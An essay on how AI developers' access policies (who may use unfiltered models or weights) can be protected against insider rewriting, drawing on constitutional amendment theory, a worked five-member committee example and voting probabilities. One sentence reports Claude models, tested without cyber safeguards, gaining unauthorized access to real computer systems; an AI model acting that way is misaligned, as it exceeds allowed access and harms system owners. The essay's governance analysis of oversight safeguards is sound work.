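# Constitutional amendment rules as models for changing who may access frontier AI

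## Access policies and the people who can rewrite them

Companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, give different people different levels of access. The public gets a version with filters that block dangerous requests. A security firm may get a version with fewer filters after the developer checks who it is. Some employees work with models that nobody outside the company has seen, and a few can reach the files that make a model run. A company's access policy is its set of rules on who may use which model, in what form, for what purpose and under what supervision. These rules need not be in one document, and the publicly known ones are spread across safety frameworks, product announcements and partner programs.

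The people bound by many of these rules, above all the executives and the administrators who run the systems, can often rewrite them. Constitutions have the same problem with presidents and parliaments, and constitutional lawyers have worked on it for more than two centuries. Their remedies include large majorities, ratification by separate bodies, waiting periods, clauses that nobody may amend, and courts that strike down amendments. An AI company could consider adopting any of these.

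### What an access policy covers

The most consequential permission concerns the model weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model with no filter and no log. Under plans from October 2024 that Anthropic (2026) still keeps on its policy page, no one would hold permanent, high-level access to the weights. An employee who needed them would give a reason, confirm the request on a hardware device, get approval, and receive temporary access with as few permissions as the job allowed. Anthropic called these plans non-binding. In August 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the company had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. The company evidently thought the work unfinished, because in November it delayed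 the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security around its weights (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

Access policies also cover versions of a model without misuse filters. A misuse filter is usually a classifier, a separate program that checks the model's inputs and outputs and blocks prohibited material such as malware. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, as the security blog rud.is (2026) points out, and differ in how much the classifiers block. Fable 5 went on general release, while Mythos 5 runs without cyber safeguards and is available only to invited organizations. Anthropic also gives outside evaluators versions with reduced safeguards, because a filter would hide what the model can do. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude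 models, running without cyber safeguards for testing, gained unauthorized access to real computer systems after someone misconfigured the test environment.

Unfiltered access can also spread without anyone deciding to grant it. For eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had this access, and outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic. Anthropic later searched the transcripts, which it could do only because it still had the raw conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

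Unreleased internal models raise a different question, because outsiders may not know they exist. Anthropic disclosed one, "Model 2", in its August 2026 risk report. It appears to be more powerful than Mythos, and the company had no plan to release it, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Employees could still use it. Internal rules can restrict what a model is used for as well as who uses it. For example, Anthropic has introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones, which Gangwar (2026) described in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

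Developers run vetting programs for outside partners. OpenAI began its program, Trusted Access for Cyber, as a pilot in February 2026. Individuals verify their identity and companies apply for a whole team, PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, and members can request additional tiers if they give further proof that they are legitimate defenders. In April the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI was shifting its effort from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets them. OpenAI also gave the US and British government institutes for AI testing access to its GPT-5.4-Cyber model. In May it announced a limited preview of a successor in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).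 By June, participating security vendors could build GPT-5.5 with this access into their customer products and services, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). If a developer relies more on vetting and less on filters, preventing misuse depends more on the access policy and on who can change it.

### Rules that their own subjects can edit

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes recommendations for the whole industry. One applies once AI can automate research or dramatically speed it up. Anthropic argues that a developer should then be able to make a strong case that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use its models to do significantly more catastrophic harm. This would probably require an internal usage policy and controls that keep employees, "up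 to and including the company's CEO", from getting around it. Anthropic does not promise unconditionally to meet this standard by itself.

Technical controls can stop a chief executive from opening an unfiltered model without permission, but they can't stop one who first has the policy changed to permit it. The system will log the session as authorized, and a reviewer who compares the log with the current rules will find no violation.

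Small edits to a policy can matter a good deal. In May 2025 Anthropic altered a footnote in its scaling policy so that one of its security standards no longer had to hold against sophisticated insiders. Before that, the policy had expressly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic described the revision as minor, and there may have been good engineering reasons for it, since such insiders are very hard to stop. But it reduced the protection the policy promised against the company's own people.

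Access rules for customers can change just as easily. According to its documentation at release, Fable 5 would pass some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model without telling users. Researchers objected, and in June 2026 the company announced that it would make the limit visible (Fortune, 2026). Most users probably welcomed the change, but the company could loosen a rule just as readily.

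An outside overseer does not solve the problem if the company keeps the power to write the rules. Facebook set up its Oversight Board in 2020 as a kind of supreme court for content decisions, with funding that eventually passed $200 million. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg ended fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting or warning the board. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, Stanger (2026) concludes from this that a company that sets up its own overseer also controls that overseer's remit and lifespan. Stanger makes the same complaint about Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to offer its most capable model only to some 50 vetted partners. The decision may well have been responsible, but a single firm made it alone. Public deliberation might not have produced a better list of partners, but the point about the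 Oversight Board is harder to answer, because the board had no authority over changes to the rules themselves.

### How constitutions meet the same problem

Presidential term limits show that a rule's strength depends on how hard it is to change. China's constitution limited the president to two consecutive terms until March 2018, when the National People's Congress voted 2,958 to 2 to delete the limit. Xi Jinping, who was about to begin his second term, could then stay beyond it without breaking the rule. The Twenty-second Amendment sets a similar limit in the United States, but removing it would require two-thirds of both houses of Congress to propose a new amendment and three-quarters of the states, 38 of 50, to ratify it.

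Entrenchment is the legal term for making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules. Congress can pass an ordinary bill by a simple majority in each house, but it cannot remove the two-term limit on presidents that way. An amendment rule sets out who may change a set of rules and by what steps. It is a rule about other rules, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called a secondary rule. Amendment rules often require a supermajority, a share of votes larger than a simple majority. If everyone votes, a body of 100 needs 51 votes for a simple majority and 67 for a two-thirds supermajority, while a committee of five needs three and four.

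China's amendment rule also required a supermajority of two-thirds of all deputies. This made no difference because the Communist Party controls who becomes a deputy. A voting threshold protects a rule only if some of the people needed to meet it are free to refuse.

There is also a case against entrenchment, because circumstances change and drafters make mistakes. Thomas Jefferson thought a constitution should be reviewed every 19 years, a figure that Frazier (2026) cites in *Interpreting Claude's Constitution*. AI developers would find 19 years far too long. The commentator thezvi (2026) adds in *Anthropic Risk Report* that nobody will dare to write strict rules if they can never be relaxed. But thezvi also expects developers to move their risk thresholds when a model crosses one in a way that seems harmless, and wants the bar for such changes to be much higher than it is, especially when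 a decision is pending. A good amendment rule must allow corrections but make it hard to rewrite a rule because it has just become inconvenient.

As Frazier (2026) explains in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, "AI constitutions" such as Anthropic's Claude's Constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how a model should behave. They differ from access policies, which govern the people who use the model, and a developer could have an excellent version of one and a very weak version of the other.

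Companies also differ from states. A company has owners, who expect a return and may have a say in who runs it. Employees can resign and customers can go to a competitor, while most citizens cannot easily leave their country. The group that decides may be five people instead of a legislature and an electorate. Companies can also change their rules faster. Anthropic put five versions of its scaling policy into effect between February and July 2026, whereas the United States has adopted 27 constitutional amendments since 1789. A company is also subject to a state, which can make its own demands. Stanger recounts, for example, that in June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days of early access to certain frontier models.

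### The example company

An invented case makes it possible to count votes. The example company is an AI developer that trains frontier models and keeps unfiltered versions of them for testing. A five-member access committee decides who may use what. Its members are the chief executive, the head of security, the head of research, one outside director, who sits on the board but does not work for the company, and one outside trustee, who belongs to a separate body with a duty to the public. The heads of security and research report to the chief executive. The company's access policy has three rules:

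1. No one uses an unfiltered model alone.
2. The company logs all use, and an outside reviewer may inspect the logs.
3. The committee may change the policy by majority vote.

As rules of conduct, the first two are sensible. Requiring a second person resembles the approval Anthropic planned for access to its weights, and an open log would have exposed a failure like the one on the contractor platforms much sooner. But suppose the chief executive wants to use an unfiltered model alone over a weekend. Doing so secretly is risky because the log will record the session and the reviewer may read it. It is safer to propose an amendment adding the words "except the chief executive" to the first rule. The motion passes by three votes to two, with the support of the heads of security and research, whose promotions depend on the chief executive. The rules then permit the weekend session.

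The two outsiders can argue and ask the committee to record their dissent, but they cannot stop the change without winning over one of the chief executive's subordinates. The five members can form ten different groups of three, and the only one without an outsider consists of the chief executive and two subordinates.

The head of research might propose the exception in good faith, because a deadline is close and no second person is free. The committee might agree for the same reason and then forget to repeal it. A later chief executive with worse intentions could then use it.

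The committee could change the logging rule in the same way. It could also change the rule on majority votes, since nothing in that rule exempts it from change. The committee could vote three to two to give the chief executive sole power to amend the policy, and it could not then vote to take that power back.

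## Rules for changing rules, and whether they can change themselves

The example company's rules on solo use and logging govern what people do with models, while its rule on majority votes governs how the committee may change the rules. H. L. A. Hart built a theory of law on this difference in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Primary rules impose duties to act or refrain from acting, and secondary rules confer powers over the primary ones. A small community could manage with primary rules alone, but it would have no agreed way to tell which rules count, change outdated ones, or decide whether someone has broken one. Peter Suber recalls in *The Dilemma*, a chapter of *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990), that Hart considered the step to secondary rules as important as the invention of the wheel.

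An access policy needs all three kinds of secondary rule that Hart described. A rule of recognition identifies which rules count as law, a rule of change sets out how to make and alter them, and a rule of adjudication authorizes someone to decide whether a person has broken them.

| Hart's term | Part of an access policy | In the example company |
|---|---|---|
| Primary rule | The permission or prohibition | No one uses an unfiltered model alone |
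| Rule of change | The power to edit permissions | The committee may change the policy by majority vote |
| Rule of recognition | The test of which version of the policy is in force | None written down |
| Rule of adjudication | The body that settles disputes | None written down |

Both gaps could cause trouble. Suppose the committee lets the head of research use an unfiltered model alone until Friday. On Saturday the minutes show that the exception has lapsed, but the policy on the internal website still includes it and the access software still allows the session. If the outside reviewer cites the minutes to object, the head of research can cite the website and the software in reply. This worry is realistic, given the software setting that switched off Anthropic's filters on its contractor platforms.

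The lack of a rule of adjudication is easier to exploit. The reviewer may inspect the logs, but no one has the power to rule that a session broke the policy. If the committee takes on that job, a majority may not need to amend anything, because three members could decide that a chief executive is not "alone" when a colleague is elsewhere in the building.

### Whose acceptance counts in a company

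A written rule of recognition would help, but someone would have to recognize that rule too. Hart's answer was that the ultimate rule of recognition exists only in officials' shared practice of treating certain things as law. It is neither valid nor invalid, just as nobody could check the standard meter bar in Paris against itself. People can learn what the rule is only by observing what officials do.

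Hart was less clear about who has to accept the rule. In *Hart's Theory of Acceptance*, Suber finds some passages that mention only officials and others that include citizens. Citizens contribute mainly by acquiescing, often without knowing what the law is. Officials have to use the rule as a shared standard in their work.

Most employees of an AI company resemble citizens in this respect. The officials could be the directors, the committee members or the company's lawyers, but the best candidates are probably the administrators who set permissions in the software. Suppose the policy forbids solo sessions, and the chief executive emails an administrator to ask for one. If administrators routinely grant such requests, the company's working rule of recognition is that the chief executive decides, regardless of the written policy. If administrators instead ask for proof of a committee vote,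 the committee has real authority.

Judges also matter, since a company exists under a state's law. They would look to company law and the company's charter, and might care little about administrators' habits. But a lawsuit can take months, and someone with access to model weights may need only a weekend to copy them. A company that wants its amendment rule to work should therefore teach its administrators how to recognize a valid amendment, and protect those who refuse to carry out an invalid one.

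### Ross's puzzle

*The Concept of Law* left open whether a rule of change can apply to itself. In a later essay, "Self-Referring Laws" (1964), Hart argued that it can, but either answer seems to create a problem. If the example company's majority rule cannot change itself, either nobody can ever change it or some higher rule must govern how it is changed. The same question would apply to that higher rule and to any rule above it. If the majority rule can change itself, it seems to authorize a rule that contradicts it.

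Hart's essay, as Suber notes, replied to an early version of this last difficulty by the Danish jurist and logician Alf Ross, who gave the fullest version in a 1969 article in the journal *Mind*. Suber, in *Self-Application*, sets out Ross's argument as a deduction. Applied to a vote that gives the chief executive sole power to amend the policy, it runs as follows:

1. A change to the policy is valid if, and only if, at least three committee members vote for it.
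2. Three members have voted for a new amendment rule, under which a change is valid if, and only if, the chief executive signs it.
3. Therefore the new amendment rule is valid, and a change is valid if, and only if, the chief executive signs it.

A change that three members support and the chief executive refuses to sign is valid under line 1 and invalid under line 3. The conclusion therefore contradicts the premise it came from, which cannot happen in a valid deduction from consistent premises. Ross inferred that an amendment rule cannot lawfully replace itself with an incompatible one. Renumbering the rule would not cause this contradiction, because the old and new versions would make the same changes valid.

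The natural objection is that the two rules never apply at the same time, since the majority rule holds until the vote and the chief executive's power begins after it. On Ross's position, the new rule gets all its authority from the old one, so the old rule must still stand as a premise when anyone draws the conclusion. The order of events doesn't change this, because the steps of a deduction don't happen at different times and a premise can't expire between them.

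Another of Ross's arguments would rule out even harmless changes. An amendment rule that applies to itself must refer to itself, and Ross thought such references were meaningless. In "this sentence is false", the words "this sentence" refer to a sentence that contains the same words, and so on without end. Hart replied that a clause forbidding changes to a whole section, "including this section", is meaningful because it also refers to other things. Suber sides with Hart and notes that Ross later narrowed his objection to sentences that refer only to themselves. This helps anyone drafting an amendment rule, because a rule that protects itself along with others has the form Hart defended.

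### Three ways out

Ross knew that countries do change their amendment rules and explained this with an unwritten rule that stands above every constitution. Suber quotes Ross's wording in *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*. In paraphrase, the rule is to obey the authority that the amendment clause sets up until that authority names a successor, then to obey the successor, and so on indefinitely. On this view, the committee names the chief executive as its successor under a highest rule that stays the same, which removes the contradiction.

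Ross's solution requires a permanent rule that nobody enacted. Suber objects that the only reason to believe in this rule is that it removes the contradiction, and needing a rule does not prove that it exists. Suber also thinks Ross was wrong to assume that every valid rule must follow from an earlier valid rule. If that were true, each rule would need an infinite series of earlier rules, and no legal system could have started.

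Suber's own answer is that a new amendment clause becomes law because officials and the public accept it as law, whether or not it can be logically derived from the old one. Similarly, two parties to a contract can replace a clause that restricts changes to it, because the contract's authority comes from their agreement and they have now agreed to something else. Hart had made a related point, writing "Here all that succeeds is success" about courts that settle new constitutional questions and win acceptance for their power to do so only afterwards.

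History supports Suber here. By Suber's count, 47 American states had used their constitutional amendment clauses to amend those same clauses. No court had struck down any of these changes, and apparently nobody except Ross had called them contradictory. Suber concludes that the contradiction is real and that law tolerates it.

Other writers deny that there is a contradiction. *Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* (2015), an article in the *Canadian Journal of Law and Jurisprudence*, traces the puzzle to Ross's use of a basic logic that cannot represent time. Giving each statement a date changes the deduction. Suppose that on Friday a change is valid if and only if three members vote for it. That day, three members vote that from Saturday a change will be valid if and only if the chief executive signs it. From Saturday, the chief executive's signature decides. The deduction keeps all its premises,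 because it is still true on Saturday that three votes were enough on Friday.

This seems the better answer to the logical question. Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, accepts that logicians may find a solution but argues that law can do without one, which also seems right. For an access policy, this disagreement matters less than the fact that the vote giving the chief executive sole power can succeed under all three approaches. Under Ross's unwritten rule, the committee has named a successor. Under Suber's account, the change stands if people accept it, and in the dated version, the change follows from the old rule. So if the drafters did not protect the amendment rule, the company cannot rely on logic to protect it.

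If acceptance makes rules valid, as Suber argues, an improper change can become the policy when administrators go along with it. Suber and Hart meant to describe how law works, and neither claimed that whatever people accept is legitimate.

### Whether a lawmaker can bind its successors

When the committee makes the chief executive the only person who can make amendments, it gives away its own power. Hart distinguished two kinds of lawmaker by whether they can do this, drawing on a debate about whether God could make a stone too heavy for God to lift. A lawmaker with continuing omnipotence can pass any law at any time, except one that permanently reduces its own power. A lawmaker with self-embracing omnipotence can pass even that law, but will have less power afterwards.

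Lawyers have traditionally treated the British Parliament's power as continuing, so that no Parliament can stop a later one from repealing its Acts. Suber writes in *Conclusions and Explorations* that British lawyers have argued over whether Parliament could irrevocably abolish the House of Lords, since the Lords would have to consent to the loss of its own power.

If the example company's committee has continuing power, a later majority can reverse a vote to hand the policy to the chief executive forever. But the committee also can't bind itself to safeguards. If it decides on Monday that future changes need four votes, three members can ignore that on Tuesday. If the committee's power is self-embracing, it can protect good rules against its successors, but it can also give up control of the policy permanently. A drafter who wants this protection must therefore limit who can use the power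 to entrench, and for what.

Hart's distinction does not show which kind of power a given body has. In Suber's view, any limit described as permanent lasts only as long as later generations accept it. A middle position is that a lawmaker can bind its successors to a procedure while leaving them free to pass any law by that procedure. Most of the protections a company would want are procedural limits of this kind.

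### The two-step change

Suppose the weekend exception alarms the two outsiders, and they persuade the committee to repeal it and add a fourth rule: changes to the rules on solo use and logging need four of the five votes. The chief executive and the heads of security and research have three votes between them, so they can no longer restore the exception directly. But the majority rule still covers every other change, including changes to the fourth rule. The three insiders can change the policy in two steps:

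1. They vote three to two to replace "four" with "three" in the fourth rule.
2. They vote three to two to let the chief executive use an unfiltered model alone.

Both votes comply with the rules in force at the time, and both could happen at the same meeting. The two outsiders lose each time, even though changing the rule on solo use formally required a four-fifths majority.

Suppose it takes *p* votes to change a protected rule and *q* votes to change the clause that sets *p*. A group of *k* members can change the rule directly if *k* is at least *p*. If *k* is at least *q*, the group can first lower *p* to *k* and then change the rule. The number of votes actually needed is therefore the smaller of *p* and *q*. Here that is three, so raising *p* from four to five would not make the rule any harder to change. If another clause sets *q*, and changing that clause takes *r* votes, the number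 needed is the smallest of the three.

Australian colonies made this mistake repeatedly. The 1855 constitution of New South Wales required two-thirds majorities for certain changes to the elected Legislative Assembly and the appointed Legislative Council. In 1857 the legislature repealed those requirements by an ordinary Act. Loveland (2023), in *Assessing the Legitimacy of Referendums as a Vehicle for Constitutional Amendment*, found that no member of either house suggested during the bill's passage that repeal needed more than an ordinary majority. Arthur Berriedale Keith's *Responsible Government in the Dominions* records a claim at the time that the repeal was illegal, but the claim failed.

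Queensland copied the New South Wales provisions into its own constitution in 1867 and repeated the flaw of not protecting the provisions themselves. Its legislature removed one of them by ordinary majority in 1871, amid fierce controversy. Charles Lilley, who sponsored the repeal, called the lack of protection a "singular omission".

The flaw had larger consequences in 1908. Queensland's premier, William Kidston, wanted to let voters approve bills that the Legislative Council had rejected. According to Loveland, Kidston believed that this reform needed a two-thirds majority in the Council and had no prospect of getting it. The government therefore introduced one bill to remove the two-thirds requirement and another to create the referendums. The first bill passed its second reading in the Council by two votes, and both bills became law.

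A later government needed no special majority to abolish the Council, only an ordinary Act. It had already secured the appointment of 14 new members who would vote for abolition. The Act received royal assent in March 1922, according to Queensland Parliament's *Abolition of the Legislative Council*. Hungary's parliament used a similar two-step change against a four-fifths rule in 2010.

### Double entrenchment and the Trethowan case

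Double entrenchment closes this route by making the amendment rule at least as hard to change as the rules it protects. In the algebra above, it makes *q* at least as large as *p*. The example company could reword its fourth rule to read, "Changes to the rules on solo use, logging and majority votes, and to this rule, need four of the five votes." This wording covers the majority rule because three members could otherwise rewrite that rule to apply "despite anything else in this policy".

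The insiders' three votes are no longer enough for either step. Any four of the five members include at least one outsider, so the chief executive must now win over someone whose promotion does not depend on the chief executive. The two outsiders can also block any change to these rules if they vote together.

Drafters had used double entrenchment before the best-known court case on it. The South Africa Act of 1909 required two-thirds of a joint sitting of parliament to take away voting rights on grounds of race, and the same majority to repeal that protection. Delaware's company law protects supermajority clauses in corporate charters in a similar way. But the case that let judges decide whether a legislature could use double entrenchment to bind its successors came from New South Wales.

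Jack Lang, the Labor premier of New South Wales, tried to abolish the Legislative Council in 1926 but failed when some of his own side deserted him. The conservatives who replaced him expected him to win again in 1930, so in 1929 they added section 7A to the state constitution. It required any bill to abolish the Council to pass both houses and then, at least two months later, win a majority in a referendum. Subsection 6 applied the same procedure to any bill to repeal section 7A itself, a protection the earlier provisions lacked.

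Few of those involved seem to have expected the section to bind anyone. Loveland quotes ministers who told parliament that a later parliament could repeal it, and Lang dismissed it as "so much waste paper". Lang's party won 55 of the 90 Assembly seats in 1930. That December, both houses passed one bill to repeal section 7A and another to abolish the Council, without a referendum on either. The opposition let the bills through the Council so that the courts could settle the question. Arthur Trethowan, a member of the Council, then sued to stop anyone from presenting the bills for royal assent. One defendant was the Council's president, Sir John Peden, who had done most of the drafting of section 7A.

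Trethowan won in the state's Supreme Court, and the High Court of Australia upheld the result by three votes to two in *Attorney-General for the State of New South Wales v Trethowan* (1931). The majority relied on Britain's Colonial Laws Validity Act of 1865, which gave colonial legislatures full power over their own constitutions and procedures if they passed such laws in the "manner and form" that existing law required. Section 7A was existing law, so a bill to repeal it had to go to the voters. Justice Starke quoted Keith's observation that Queensland's government had escaped its two-thirds rule in 1908 because the rule did not cover its own repeal.

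The judges disagreed about how far a legislature can bind itself. Justice Dixon, in the majority, thought that New South Wales could prescribe how later laws must pass but could not make its constitution any more rigid than that. Chief Justice Gavan Duffy, who dissented along with Justice McTiernan, argued that the legislature that imposed the referendum requirement could also remove it, and that the legislature of 1929 could not reduce the powers of the legislature of 1930. The Privy Council in London, then the highest court of appeal for Australian cases, sided with the majority and held in *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan* (1932) that even presenting the repeal bill for assent without a referendum would be unlawful.

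Section 7A still allowed the constitution to change. Voters narrowly approved a reform of the Council in 1933 and rejected a proposal to abolish it in 1961. The decision left open how strictly Australian courts would enforce such rules. *Attorney General (WA) v Marquet* (Johnston, 2017) describes some 25 years in which Western Australia's procedural requirements seemed to place no significant restraint on its parliament. The High Court then enforced a requirement that changes to the electoral system pass by absolute majorities, meaning majorities of all members and not just of those voting.

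### What a company can take from the case

Trethowan won because the legislature of New South Wales was subject to a higher law, so the judges could enforce section 7A without deciding whether a supreme lawmaker can bind itself. An access committee is also a subordinate body. The company's board could adopt a short resolution allowing the committee to change the policy, including its amendment rules, only by the procedure in force at the time. The board could still repeal the resolution, so the same problem would remain at board level. But to bypass that procedure, the chief executive would then need the support of a majority of the board, which is harder to get than two subordinates' votes.

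The timing of the lawsuit also helped, because the court intervened before the bills became law, when one official still had to present them. A company reaches the same point when an administrator loads a new policy into the access software. A person or program should check at that point that four members approved the change. Changes to the checking program should require the same check, because otherwise three members could have an engineer lower the number of approvals it requires.

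Double entrenchment can still fail if the drafters overlook another way to change the rules. Suber points out that constitutional conventions often change an amendment clause by replacing the whole constitution. A committee could likewise adopt "Access Policy 2.0" by simple majority and declare the old policy obsolete. The fourth rule should therefore cover replacement and repeal as well as amendment.

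Having several amendment procedures in one policy creates a similar risk. Suber's *The Denial of Self-Application* describes a "see-saw" method, in which people use one amendment procedure to change another and then use the changed one to amend the first. If the example company let the chief executive and the head of security make emergency changes to any part of the policy, they could lower the four-vote requirement to two and then change whatever they liked. The emergency procedure, even if otherwise sensible, must not apply to the protected rules.

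A more basic objection is that a majority can set a hurdle for its successors that it has not cleared itself. The government of New South Wales passed section 7A by ordinary majorities in both houses, without the referendum it required of later governments. The Labor opposition complained about this at the time, and Loveland thinks the asymmetry bears on whether the section was legitimate. In the example company, three insiders could vote for the chief executive's exception and then, by the same three votes, require four votes to repeal it. If a more independent head of security later voted with the two outsiders, the three would have a majority but still could not remove the exception. The committee can prevent this by requiring any rule that sets a higher hurdle to clear that hurdle before taking effect.

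## Supermajorities and tiers of protection

The example company's reworded fourth rule requires four of the committee's five votes, which is not obviously the right number. Requiring only three would put the chief executive and the two subordinates back in control, but requiring all five would let any one member block a sensible correction.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock worked out how to choose such a number in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they consider a group member choosing a voting rule before knowing what the group will vote on. The member faces two kinds of cost. External costs are the losses the member expects from other people's decisions. These are highest if anyone can act for the whole group and fall to zero under unanimity, because nobody would consent to their own harm. Decision-making costs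 are the time and effort of reaching agreement, which rise with the number of people who must agree.

Agreement becomes much harder to reach as the required share of votes approaches unanimity. If a proposal needs three votes out of five and one supporter demands something unreasonable in return, the proposer can turn to someone else. Under unanimity the proposer needs every vote, so each voter can hold out for most of the benefit, and many good bargains never happen. The best rule minimizes the combined burden of reaching agreement and of the harm that decisions impose on people who did not agree to them. Buchanan and Tullock found no reason why that rule should usually be a simple majority.

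They also concluded that a group should use different rules for different decisions. When a decision could take away something valuable that people already have, external costs stay high unless nearly everyone must agree. Their example is a zoning board that needs the consent of almost all the neighbors before it changes the permitted use of a plot. An AI company could likewise let three members add a security firm to a partner program but require more votes before anyone may copy model weights, since nobody can reliably recall a copy.

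Buchanan and Tullock's theory needs some adjustment for a company. It assumes that members weigh the losses they would bear themselves, but most of the people a misused model could harm have no vote on an access committee. A committee that considered only its own members' losses would probably set the threshold too low.

A company should also settle its thresholds before anyone has a particular exception in mind. In the theory, members pick a fair rule because they can't tell whether they will be on the winning side later. Ohio's Republican legislators could guess fairly well when they asked voters in August 2023 to raise the threshold for constitutional amendments from 50 to 60 percent. A vote on abortion rights was three months away, and the pro-abortion-rights side had won between 52 and 59 percent of the vote in Michigan, Kentucky and Kansas. The political scientist George Tsebelis recounts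 in *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments* (2025) that 57 percent of Ohio's voters rejected the higher threshold. In November, 57 percent approved the abortion amendment, which would have failed under the proposed rule.

### Blocking minorities

A blocking minority is the smallest group whose refusal defeats a proposal. If a proposal needs *k* votes from *n* voters, the blocking minority has *n* − *k* + 1 members. On a committee of five, the blocking minority is three members when a proposal needs three votes, two when it needs four, and one when it needs five.

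In 2017, Benin's National Assembly narrowly blocked a package of amendments that would have changed about a third of the constitution. The package included the president's proposal to replace the limit of two five-year terms with a single six-year term. It needed the votes of three-quarters of the 83 members, or 63, just to go forward for debate, so 21 members could block it. According to Tsebelis, 22 voted against and one abstained, which left the package three votes short. A single term might well have been an improvement, but one commentator thought the opponents feared opening a Pandora's box. A drawback of a high threshold is that it also stops changes that people oppose mainly out of caution.

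The abstention counted as a refusal because the rule required a share of all members. A rule that counts only votes cast is weaker. If the example company required two-thirds of votes cast, the three insiders could wait for one outsider to miss a meeting and then win three to one. India guards against low attendance by requiring both two-thirds of the members present and voting and a majority of all members. For a small committee, it is simpler to count every seat, so that an absence has the same effect as a no vote.

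### Why independence matters as much as the threshold

Suppose that someone proposes an abusive change and each of the five members, deciding independently, would back it with probability 0.2. At a threshold of three, it passes if three, four or five members support it. The probability is

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058,

or 5.8 percent. At four votes only the last two terms count, and the probability falls to 0.67 percent.

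Now suppose the proposal is good, and each member blocks it with probability 0.2 out of caution or misunderstanding. If passage requires three votes, the proposal fails when at least three members block it, which again happens 5.8 percent of the time. If passage requires four votes, two blockers are enough, and it fails 26 percent of the time.

These figures apply only if the members vote independently. If the heads of security and research always vote with the chief executive, the committee effectively has three voters, one with three votes. With a threshold of three votes, an abusive change then passes whenever the chief executive backs it, which is 20 percent of the time. With a threshold of four, it also needs at least one outsider's vote, and passes 7.2 percent of the time.

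| Votes needed | Abusive change passes, independent members | Good change fails, independent members | Abusive change passes, three vote as one | Good change fails, three vote as one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.67% | 26% | 7.2% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 67% | 0.8% | 49% |

A committee of five people who vote independently under simple majority rule is thus slightly safer against abuse than one that requires four votes out of five but has three members who vote as a bloc. The company could also make abuse much less likely by having the head of security report to the outside director. If the head of security then voted independently, an abusive change would pass 2.1 percent of the time when four votes are required, down from 7.2 percent.

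The table can also show when a fourth vote is worth requiring. If members are independent, requiring four votes instead of three stops about 5 more of every 100 abusive changes proposed, but also blocks about 20 more of every 100 good ones. If both kinds of proposal are equally common, the fourth vote is worth requiring only when an abusive change does more than four times as much damage as the loss of a good one. That is easier to believe about access to weights than about the membership of a partner program. If three members vote as a bloc, the fourth vote stops about 13 more abusive changes per 100 and blocks only about 3 more good ones, so it is worth requiring even if an abusive change does only a quarter as much damage as the loss of a good one. A company that can't make its committee members independent therefore has more reason to raise the threshold.

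The probability of 0.2 is invented, and real probabilities would vary by member and by proposal. For example, a chief executive who proposes an abusive change will certainly vote for it. But the effect of the bloc doesn't depend on the exact figure.

### The denominator problem

The same fraction can be much harder to reach in a large body than in a small one. *Constitutional Amendment Rules* (Dixon and Holden, 2011) calls this the denominator problem and illustrates it with members who vote by tossing a coin. A proposal that needs two-thirds passes 50 percent of the time in a body of three, 34 percent in a body of six, 8 percent in a body of 24 and less than 1 percent in a body of 100. Chance often produces a lopsided vote in a small group, but the vote in a large group is nearly always close to the average opinion, so a large group that is evenly divided will almost never reach two-thirds.

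Dixon and Holden looked for this effect in the constitutions of 41 American states and found that states with larger lower houses tended to pass fewer amendments. An increase of one standard deviation in the size of the lower house was associated with 0.27 fewer amendments a year, about 15 percent below the average. In another paper, they modeled the growth of Congress and the number of states since the founding. They estimated that to keep federal amendments as easy as they originally were, the two-thirds requirement would have had to fall to 53 percent in the House and 59 percent in the Senate, and the three-quarters requirement for the states to 62 percent. That estimate assumes that the founders chose the best possible thresholds, which they may not have done.

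The coin-toss model also assumes that members decide separately, but party discipline can make a parliament of several hundred people behave like a committee of three or four. A large body is therefore hard to win over only if many of its members decide independently.

Fractions of a small committee must be rounded up to whole votes, so two-thirds, three-quarters and four-fifths of five votes all come to four. The choice between them matters once the committee's size changes. The next table shows how many votes each fraction requires and how many the chief executive controls if every subordinate is loyal.

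| Committee | Two-thirds | Three-quarters | Four-fifths | Votes the chief executive controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five members | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Four, after an outsider resigns | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Six, after one more subordinate joins | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Seven, after two more subordinates join | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |

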